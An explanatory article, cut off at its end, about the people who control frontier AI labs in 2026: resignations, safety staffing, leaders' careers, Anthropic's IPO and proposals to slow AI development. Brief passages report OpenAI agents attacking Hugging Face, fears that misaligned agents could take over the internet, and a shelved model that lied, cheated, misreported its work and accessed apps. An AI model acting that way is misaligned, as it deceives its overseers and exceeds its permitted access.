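David Silver, a prominent DeepMind researcher in London, left earlier in the year and raised $1.1 billion for his start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, which few employees in any industry could do. But $1.1 billion would cover only about ten days of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. A famous researcher can leave to direct a new laboratory, but directing a frontier laboratory takes much more money than Silver raised.

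Other employees have tried to gain power without leaving. About 300 DeepMind staff in London have sought to form a union over military AI contracts, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The union could represent up to 1,000 people if Google recognised it. Unlike a resignation, a union would let staff keep pressing the company after it refused them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had joined from OpenAI earlier that year, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people in the industry sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior figures were more open about this in private, according to Nairametrics'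 *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

He objected to both the danger and who was making the decision. In the Turkish text of the thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he calls the race an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack, its internal messaging app. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken the risks to heart, and that Anthropic's staff understood them but believed no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

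Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a way to raise the company's value. His resignation post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios published the interview.

Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that two other Anthropic researchers spoke out that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. Senior employees rarely say this in public about an employer preparing to sell shares.

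Coxon urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He wanted laboratories to agree on a slower pace, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Some of what followed looks like success. Within weeks, Dario Amodei called on AI developers to slow the release of new capabilities, though Anthropic had just launched another model, Opus 5.5, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic said in its October prospectus that it would not slow down on its own. In November, however, it delayed a training run and paused some releases.

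Coxon probably didn't cause any of this. Anthropic had called for a coordinated and verifiable slowdown before he resigned, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August. Coxon may have made Anthropic's later delay easier to defend inside the company, but the known dates fit just as well with Amodei deciding for other reasons.

Coxon accepted that his departure would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He was one of about 5,000 employees, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together in 2023.

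The public did learn from Coxon's resignation what some insiders believed. Sharma and Monalisa argue in the Indian Express that people should not have to depend on employees speaking out to learn that something may be going wrong in an AI company. Coxon could afford to give up his shares, but many of his colleagues may feel that they can't.

### How many people work on safety?

The people whose job is to find dangers in a model are a small part of the workforce. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gives a rough estimate that the companies' staff focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Airliners on those routes carry about 250 to 400 passengers. If the five companies had 300 safety workers between them, that would be less than 2 per cent of their workforce.

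Stephen McAleese tried a more systematic method in September 2025, listing AI safety organisations and company teams and estimating the staff of each. He estimated that about 600 people worldwide work full-time in technical safety research, and another 500 in policy and other non-technical work. Those totals include people at universities and charities, so they are consistent with a few hundred at the companies. He had to guess the numbers for many organisations, and people who divide their time between safety and other research are hard to classify.

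Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. He based this on what he had seen from inside, and he counted only researchers concerned with the long-term risk of losing control of AI. He left out people who block spam, test for bias or stop users from getting help with weapons. A company that included them as safety staff could honestly report a number several times as large.

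Even the larger count would include few people who can refuse a release. Most safety staff run tests and write reports for the people who approve releases.

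## Who are these people, and where do they work?

About 77 people have a final vote or a power of approval, and outsiders know some of them only by job title. Twenty people with public careers are easier to describe. They are the chief executive, head of research, chief scientist and board chair of each company, plus Anthropic's seven founders.

The sample has 20 people: 16 who hold senior posts at the five companies, and the four Anthropic founders who hold none of those posts. Four posts at each company would make 20, but nobody clearly holds the post of chief scientist at xAI, which leaves 19. Three people hold two posts each. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk each chair the company they run, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, counts as both its head of research and its chief scientist.

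For Google, Meta and xAI, the chief executive and chair are those of the whole company (SpaceX in xAI's case), while the heads of research are from the AI unit. The sample includes Alexandr Wang as Meta's chief AI officer, but not his co-leader, Nat Friedman. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX senior vice-president, was in charge of xAI by May, according to *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026). Meta and xAI reorganise often, so one or two of these names may be out of date.

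### Twenty careers

The ages are for December 2026, and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Person | Post | Age | Born in | Education | Earlier career | In post since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | 41 | US | Left Stanford without a degree | Loopt, Y Combinator | 2019 |
| Mark Chen | Chief research officer, OpenAI | — | — | MIT degree | Financial trading | 2025 |
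| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist, OpenAI | about 35 | Poland | PhD, Carnegie Mellon | University research | 2024 |
| Bret Taylor | Chair, OpenAI | 46 | US | Master's, Stanford | Google, Facebook, Salesforce | 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 43 | US | PhD, Princeton | Baidu, Google, OpenAI | 2021 |
| Daniela Amodei | President and chair, Anthropic | 39 | US | Bachelor's, UC Santa Cruz | Stripe, OpenAI | 2021 as president |
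| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer, Anthropic | 42 | — | PhD, Harvard | Johns Hopkins, OpenAI | 2021 |
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer, Anthropic | 39 | — | MIT degree | Grouper, Google, OpenAI | — |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 38 | UK | — | Bloomberg, OpenAI | 2026 |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect, Anthropic | 36 | — | PhD, Stanford | OpenAI | 2025 |
| Christopher Olah | Head of interpretability, Anthropic | 34 | Canada | Left university without a degree | Google, OpenAI | 2021 |
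| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Alphabet | 54 | India | Master's, Stanford; MBA, Pennsylvania | Applied Materials, McKinsey | 2019 |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Head of Google DeepMind | — | Turkey | PhD, New York University | NEC Laboratories | 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief scientist, Alphabet | 50 | UK | PhD, University College London | Video games, DeepMind | 2026 |
| John Hennessy | Chair, Alphabet | 74 | US | PhD, Stony Brook | President of Stanford | 2018 |
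| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive and chair, Meta | 42 | US | Left Harvard without a degree | None | 2004 |
| Alexandr Wang | Chief AI officer, Meta | 29 | US | Left MIT without a degree | Scale AI | 2025 |
| Shengjia Zhao | Chief scientist, Meta Superintelligence Labs | — | — | PhD, Stanford | OpenAI | 2025 |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive and chair, SpaceX | 55 | South Africa | Bachelor's, Pennsylvania | PayPal, Tesla, OpenAI | 2002 |
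| Michael Nicolls | Head of xAI | — | — | — | Starlink | 2026 |

The next table adds these details up, using only the people for whom each one is known.

| Characteristic | People | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Under 45 | 11 | 16 | 69% |
| Born outside the United States | 7 | 14 | 50% |
| Hold a PhD | 8 | 18 | 44% |
| Have no degree | 4 | 18 | 22% |
| Took present post in 2024 or later | 9 | 19 | 47% |
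| Have or had a role at OpenAI | 13 | 20 | 65% |
| Have or had a role at Google | 8 | 20 | 40% |

Daniela Amodei is the only woman in the sample. A list of 15 people shaping AI, published by the news outlet Dagens, also includes just one woman, Mira Murati, who runs the start-up Thinking Machines. Only seven of those 15 people are in the sample, so overlap alone doesn't explain the similar result. Women are easier to find one level down. Lila Ibrahim is DeepMind's chief operating officer. At OpenAI, Mia Glaese took charge of the safety teams in July 2026, with Saachi Jain running safety systems under her.

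The median age is between 41 and 42. Anthropic's founders lower it because their median is 39, compared with 46 for the other nine people whose ages are known. The founders make up over a third of the sample, so any trait they share will look more common in the industry than it is.

Seven of the 14 people with a known country of birth were born outside the United States. The share for all 20 is between 35 per cent, if the other six were all born in America, and 65 per cent, if none were. Zhao, one of the six, took a first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so 35 per cent is probably too low. Most of those who came from abroad studied in America before reaching senior positions. Pachocki went from Warsaw to Carnegie Mellon, Pichai from Kharagpur to Stanford, and Kavukcuoglu from Ankara to New York University, where his supervisor was Yann LeCun, later Meta's chief AI scientist.

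Doctorates are less common among the chief executives than among the research leaders. Dario Amodei is the only one of the five chief executives with a doctorate, and two of the others never finished a first degree. Of the seven research heads and chief scientists whose education is known, five have a doctorate. Anthropic has unusually many leaders with a background in physics. Kaplan and McCandlish are theoretical physicists, and Amodei's doctorate was in biophysics. At least eight of the 20 have studied or worked at Stanford.

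### How many of them came from OpenAI?

All seven Anthropic founders worked at OpenAI and left together in December 2020, according to Mint's *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires*. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister had been vice-president of safety and policy. Brown had led the engineering behind GPT-3, the model that came before ChatGPT. Clark, a former technology reporter, had been policy director. Kaplan had been a consultant there while teaching physics at Johns Hopkins University.

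Kaplan and McCandlish co-wrote the paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* while at OpenAI. It showed that a model improves fairly predictably as developers give it more computing power, data and adjustable numbers. That finding is much of the reason companies now risk billions of dollars on a single training run.

Two others in the sample once had roles at OpenAI. Zhao was a researcher there before Meta hired him, and Musk co-founded the company and left in 2018. In total, nine of the 16 people outside OpenAI once worked there or helped to found it. Four of the 16 people outside Google once worked there: Taylor, Dario Amodei, Brown and Olah. Only Zuckerberg, Wang and Nicolls have no known link to either company.

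Google's influence is clearer outside the sample. Several of xAI's co-founders came from Google or DeepMind, including Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining at xAI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, went on to run Microsoft's consumer AI business. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI hired a prominent researcher from Meta Superintelligence Labs and the head of Google Cloud's partner programme, according to *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

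OpenAI alumni are much less common on the business side of Anthropic. Of the 11 Anthropic executives Observer profiled in November 2025, seven had worked at OpenAI: six of the founders and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research. The other four ran products, engineering, information security and finance, and had built their careers at companies such as Instagram, Stripe, Netflix and Airbnb.

Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, also works at Anthropic, and Dario Amodei's wife, Cami Clark, advises the company informally, Mint reported. Brown has become the company's negotiator, though his title barely reflects this. In June 2026 Anthropic sent him to lead talks with the Trump administration after officials complained about Dario Amodei's manner, according to Business Today's *Anthropic eyes historic listing*. He also repaired relations with Musk, which allowed Anthropic to rent computing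 capacity from him.

### Founders who stayed and founders who left

Anthropic still has all seven of its founders after almost six years. Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 co-founders, and all of them had left by the end of March 2026. Mint's *Elon Musk's xAI has lost all 8 of its original co-founders* reported that eight left between January and March. Kroiss was among the last to leave. The last was Ross Nordeen, who had reported directly to Musk and carried out many of his decisions.

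Most of the eight left in the weeks after SpaceX merged with xAI in February. Musk said that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. He brought in two senior leaders from the coding company Cursor, and Jack Garabedian as well as Nicolls from SpaceX. Garabedian, a Starlink engineer, took over the team of several hundred experts that helps train the Grok chatbot, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). By November the unit had been renamed the SpaceX Super Intelligence group and had just laid off about 60 people who worked on video and image generation, The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported.

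OpenAI has lost far more executives than Anthropic, but not from its most senior research posts. A count of its senior departures in 2026 had reached 14 at the start of September, before TechRadar published *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. By then, OpenAI had divided most of the data-centre chief's job among three other executives, so one departure could increase the number of people with some authority over computing.

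Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) lists many of the others. Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science programme, and Bill Peebles, who ran the video generator Sora, left in April. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led safety-related teams, left in July. In August two commercial leaders announced their departures within three days: Brad Lightcap after eight years, and Denise Dresser after eight months as chief revenue officer. Lightcap had already stepped down as chief operating officer in April to run special projects, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). Fidji Simo, one of the leaders who had divided computing power between research and products, became a part-time adviser because of her health.

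Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC that the company's departures attract unusual attention because OpenAI is so prominent. He said that different periods have had different leaders, but "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant" (Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits*). Brockman has an obvious interest in playing down the losses, but the sample partly supports him, since Altman, Chen, Pachocki and Taylor began the year in the posts they hold now.

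The number of senior posts has also been stable, despite a year of upheaval. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), an update of The Information's organisation chart, showed more than 30 people with power in July, as the January version had.

Google's August reshuffle was the biggest change in AI leadership since OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Jeff Dean, who left after 27 years, said that outside a public company he could make choices that weren't purely in its financial interest. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reported that Hassabis planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

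Across the five companies, chief executives have held their posts longer than research leaders. All five chief executives have run their companies for more than five years, though Musk has had an AI company for only about three. Seven of the eight heads of research and chief scientists took their present post in 2024 or later; the exception is Kaplan. Some of the seven were promoted after long careers at the same company. Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years, and Chen had been at OpenAI since 2018 when its *Leadership updates* (2025) announced his new role.

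### What Anthropic's share sale was worth

Anthropic's November 2026 listing put a market price on its founders' shares. Each of the seven founders held about 240 million shares, roughly 1.4 per cent of the company, and together they held about 10 per cent. Those shares carry some votes, but the founders control the company mainly through their single special share.

The value of each founder's stake rose quickly. In October, Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026) estimated it at $13.7 billion to $14.4 billion, based on the $58.90 per share that investors had paid in the spring. Anthropic then sold its shares to the public at $83, which made each founder worth about $20 billion. Rupert Murdoch and his family together have about as much, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026).

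Two different totals for the seven have appeared. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* gives a Reuters calculation of nearly $150 billion, while Varghese (2026), in *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?*, gives $139 billion. The lower figure is easy to check with the shareholdings that Financial Express took from the prospectus. After the sale the founders had 1.673 billion shares in all, counting options and stock units, and

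1.673 billion × $83 = $138.9 billion.

Later that day the shares were trading at roughly $99, which would have made the same holdings worth about $166 billion. A figure for a founder's wealth is hard to interpret without a date and a share price.

The prospectus shows each founder selling 3,378,378 shares. Mint and Business Today put the proceeds at about $250 million per founder, which matches a price of $74 per share, the middle of Anthropic's first price range. At the final price of $83, each founder would have received about $280 million before tax and fees.

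The founders' stakes are unusually equal, so a founder who runs the company is no richer from it than one who leads a research team. After the sale, Brown had the most shares and Dario Amodei the fewest, but the difference was only 1.5 per cent. Amodei can also vote 4.6 million shares that he has given to charitable funds.

All seven have pledged 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares to philanthropy. If they kept that promise at the $83 price, they would have about $28 billion left between them, or $4 billion each. The filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, according to IBTimes UK.

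### What the filing leaves out

Below the founders, the filing gives individual holdings for only a few people. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, is listed with about 9.5 million shares, but he owns only about 154,000 outright. The rest are options to buy shares at a fixed price. Vas Narasimhan, a director, has 176,050 shares, worth $14.6 million at the listing price. Two other directors, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, have 9,410 each, worth about $780,000. Yasmin Razavi has none in her own name, although her investment firm's funds own Anthropic stock. The filing doesn't list Benjamin Mann's holdings, although he has worked at the company since its first month.

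Only totals are available for everybody else. At June's valuation, the outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion after subtracting what holders must pay to exercise them, which averages $2.89 a share. That comes to about $18.5 million for each of 5,300 employees, but the average is nearly useless because former employees may hold some of the options and people who joined early have far more than recent hires. At most 982 people can have held options worth $100 million or more at that valuation, since 982 holdings of $100 million would account for the entire total.

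Some staff had already sold shares in April 2026, when Anthropic arranged for current and former employees, among others, to sell about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for a total of $4.66 billion. That was less than a third of the November share price. Under the main rules, employees who kept their shares could transfer up to 10 per cent on the first day of trading, and a further 35 per cent after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026.

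The listing probably created thousands of millionaires on paper, as The Korea Times says, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of them are technical leads. Outsiders know even less about OpenAI, which is still private. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in it. If that is still true, many of his employees own more of the company than he does.

### San Francisco, Silicon Valley and London

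OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Meta's is in Menlo Park and Google's is in Mountain View, both in Silicon Valley, less than an hour's drive south in light traffic. xAI spent its early years in nearby Palo Alto, but its parent, SpaceX, is based in Texas. Google DeepMind started in London in 2010 and still has its headquarters there.

| Company | Headquarters | Another research site | Where the head of AI development works |
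|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | London | San Francisco |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | London | San Francisco |
| Google DeepMind | London | Mountain View | Mountain View |
| Meta | Menlo Park | Paris | Menlo Park |
| xAI | Palo Alto (SpaceX: Starbase, Texas) | London | — |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Beijing | Hangzhou |
| Moonshot | Beijing | — | Beijing |
| Alibaba | Hangzhou | Beijing | Hangzhou |

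Google DeepMind is the only lab where the head of development works in a different country from the headquarters. In 2024 Google's image generator embarrassed the company by producing historically absurd pictures. Hassabis then demanded and got more control over AI, which concentrated power in London, 5,000 miles from Google's main offices, according to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*.

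That arrangement lasted about two years at most. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that Kavukcuoglu's promotion to chief AI architect in June 2025 came with a move from London to California. Fourteen months later, Kavukcuoglu took over the whole laboratory. DeepMind's London researchers didn't have to move, but the person who decides about their next model now works in California, eight time zones away.

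The computers are often in yet another place. OpenAI plans to lease a data centre in Ohio with up to eight gigawatts of capacity, and the first part should open in 2028. The full site would give Ohio far more frontier AI computing capacity than San Francisco, but hardly anyone in Ohio will decide what the chips are used to train.

### Eleven out of 20

A simple measure of geographical concentration is the share of the sample who work in its largest city. San Francisco has all seven Anthropic founders and OpenAI's four leaders, including Taylor, whose own company, Sierra, is also in the city. The calculation is

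(7 + 4) ÷ 20 = 55 per cent.

Zuckerberg, Wang and Zhao work in Menlo Park, and Pichai and Kavukcuoglu work in Mountain View. Hennessy is at Stanford and Hassabis is in London. The other two are Musk, who is mostly in Texas, and Nicolls, whose place of work is unconfirmed.

The result depends on who is in the sample and what counts as a city. Four of the 11 people in San Francisco are included only because they helped to found Anthropic. Without them, the city's share is seven of 16, or 44 per cent. The Bay Area, which combines San Francisco and Silicon Valley, has 17 of the 20 people, or 85 per cent, and 81 per cent without the same four founders. The Bay Area figure is the better one to quote, because people change employers within the region without moving house. It would have been 80 per cent at the start of 2025, when Kavukcuoglu was still in London.

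Headquarters are only a rough guide to where people spend their days. Clark speaks at conferences around the world, Musk flies constantly between his companies, and a board chair may come in only for meetings. Still, if any two of the 17 were counted elsewhere, three quarters of the sample would remain in one metropolitan area.

### Where do AI researchers come from?

Researchers as a whole are much more spread out than these 20 people. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. It treated them as roughly the top fifth of researchers in the field and used the country of their first degree to indicate where they came from.

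| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |

By 2022, nearly half of these researchers had earned their first degree in China, and many of them had then moved abroad. America's lead was much larger among the top 2 per cent of researchers, of whom 57 per cent worked in America and 12 per cent in China.

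The figures predate ChatGPT and cover only people who publish, while frontier companies keep much of their best work secret. They are also broken down by country, so they can't show how many researchers live in San Francisco. But they are good enough to compare with the sample, in which only Zhao is known to have a first degree from China. That is one of the seven research heads and chief scientists whose education is known, or 14 per cent, compared with 47 per cent of the conference authors.

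Age explains part of that gap. Senior people started their careers when China produced fewer AI researchers, so the top posts will reflect the intake of ten or 20 years ago. In July 2025 the investor Deedy Das posted what was said to be a list of 44 people in a younger group, Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. Half of them came from China, three quarters had a doctorate, and about 40 per cent had come from OpenAI. Meta did not publish the list itself, so these figures depend on the leak being accurate. If they are roughly right, a far larger share of the people building Meta's models came from China than of the people in charge of American laboratories.

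### DeepSeek's home-grown researchers

DeepSeek has relied much less on people trained abroad. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, most of them for only a year or so. In the sample of 20, nearly everybody has studied or worked in America, including those born elsewhere.

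Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, also studied entirely in China, at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. In a 2024 interview he said that his team consisted largely of new graduates from leading Chinese universities, doctoral students close to finishing, and people a few years out of university. Most American companies hire experienced researchers from one another, so DeepSeek's staff are probably younger than theirs. DeepSeek hasn't published its staff's ages, though, and Liang, who says he prefers fresh talent, may exaggerate how new to the field they are. Liang is about 41, close to the median age of the American sample.

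Moonshot's leaders seem to have closer ties to America. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, is in his early thirties, younger than almost everyone in the sample. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where Pachocki also earned his, and spent time at Google and at Facebook's AI laboratory. Wu Yuxin, a co-founder, also worked at Facebook's laboratory. Much less is known about the rest of the team, and the contributor list for the company's Kimi K2 model doesn't give their ages or where they studied.

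## How much choice do the people at the top have?

A person can hold an office but have little freedom to use its powers. Dario Amodei may have the authority to delay a model but feel unable to, because rivals would take his customers, investors expect growth and the American government wants to stay ahead of China. If all 77 people with a final vote or a power of approval are in that position, a list of their names shows who signs off on the decisions but little about why they make them.

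Some of the people at the top argue that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that made this argument and asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Meta's Shengjia Zhao all signed, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. The argument is convenient for the head of an AI company, but it could still be true.

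### Four leaders on slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, released on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to increase model capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown how a misaligned group of agents could behave. He feared that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

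His plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the companies keep their promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow development.

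Sam Altman agreed the same day. In a post reproduced in Zee News' *It can take over the internet*, he promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, but he set no limit on the company's pace. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and shared a July interview in which he had suggested that rivals review one another's models before release. He later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

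Demis Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. He linked it to his own proposal for an industry body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. But Hassabis had handed over the running of Google DeepMind five weeks earlier, so his support didn't commit Google to anything. Business Standard reported that these four men had found common ground. It did not include Sundar Pichai, who could have committed Google, or Mark Zuckerberg.

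None of the four promised to slow his own company by a stated amount or from a stated date. A joint promise would be legally risky, because competition authorities may treat rivals who agree to hold back products as a cartel. Amodei therefore asked the American government for a legal waiver, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also argued that companies should set voluntary standards together while they wait for new laws, which can take a long time.

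Amodei (2026) wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the evaluators had begun working with Anthropic. According to thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, both they and OpenAI's outside assessors have less access than employees do, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

Anthropic also delayed a training run and paused some releases in November, going further than it had committed to in September. Amodei now wants a law with speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human help. He still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

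### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). According to thezvi's reading of the version filed in October, the company will admit evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. A month earlier, Amodei had given recursive self-improvement as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

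Anthropic also warns investors that new models could come too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, since disclosing a risk limits their liability for fraud if that risk comes true. A prospectus may therefore present the danger of falling behind as greater than the executives think it is.

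Still, the danger appears real. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reported that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old. If the company released nothing for six months, all its models would be of an age that now brings in less than a fifth of its revenue. It wouldn't lose the rest at once, because many customers would keep using the older models. But many of the largest customers have no long contracts, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, and Anthropic has to pay most of its computing bills however much it sells.

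Anthropic's shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't outvote Amodei and his six co-founders. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reported that Anthropic warns shareholders that the founders may make decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests. Shareholders can't outvote Zuckerberg or Musk either.

Altman's position is less secure. He has kept OpenAI off the stock market for now, telling Fortune that listing the company would be "ill-advised" with so much happening in safety. OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027, so it may have given up little by waiting.

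### A game with two companies

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Suppose two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth 100. If both race or both go slow, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that races also adds 20 to both companies' expected losses from accidents, lawsuits and public anger.

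| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 0, B gets 60 |
| **A races** | A gets 60, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If B slows, A gets 60 by racing and 50 by slowing. If B races, A gets 10 by racing and nothing by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 10 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had slowed.

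The result depends on how dangerous racing is. A company always wins 30 of the market by racing, whether it goes from 50 to 80 or from 20 to 50. Call the loss that each racer adds L, which is 20 in the table. Racing pays as long as

30 > L.

If L were 35, each company would slow down even if the other raced. A leader who believes AI might kill everyone, and who counts harm to the public as well as to the company, should choose a very large L.

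But L measures only the danger that a company's own racing adds. A leader who thinks rivals will cause the disaster anyway can put L close to zero and race without feeling guilty. Two people who fear AI equally can therefore sincerely disagree about whether to slow down if rivals don't.

Real companies also face this choice again and again. Suppose each agrees to slow for as long as the other does, and to race for ever once the other has broken the agreement. A company that breaks it gains 10 in the first round, when it gets 60 instead of 50. It then loses 40 in every later round, when it gets 10 instead of 50. If a company values each round at a fraction d of the one before, keeping the agreement pays when

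40 × d ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 10, or d ≥ 0.2.

Each company would only have to care about the next round a fifth as much as this one, which doesn't sound hard. Each must also be able to see whether the other is cheating. That is difficult because a company can use a new model internally without its rivals knowing, though outside evaluators could help. A harder problem is that there may be no next round. If the first company to achieve self-improving AI wins for good, future rounds are worth almost nothing and the agreement fails.

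### What companies did under pressure

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that leaders have some choice. The company announced the decision on 28 September, just before its annual developer conference and on the same day that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*). OpenAI's head of safety systems said that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Anthropic had also given up sales in April, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

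OpenAI may not have lost much by shelving Astra, though. Customers might have disliked a model that misreported its own work, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. It also kept the underlying model for further training and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Leaders also choose how to use their computing power, whatever the pace of development. Wang and Soni reported that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Competition may have prevented a share as high as 50 per cent, but it probably didn't prevent a small increase to 8 per cent.

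The releases that followed Amodei's essay suggest the opposite. The two companies whose leaders had promised the most released four models within 16 days of it. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Sonnet 5.5 six days later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the same period, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

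Anthropic explained that it wanted to slow the development of future models that could fully automate AI research, and that Opus 5.5 wasn't one of them, Dagens PS reported. This explanation fits Amodei's worry about self-improvement better than his other worry, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on existing models.

The leaders can evidently delay a model by weeks or months, so the competition argument is wrong about short delays. It could still be right about long ones, because nobody has tried falling a year behind on purpose. Either way, Altman and Amodei belong in the count, because someone who chooses between two bad options is still making a choice. But neither sets the pace of the whole industry, and perhaps nobody does.

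### The White House commitment

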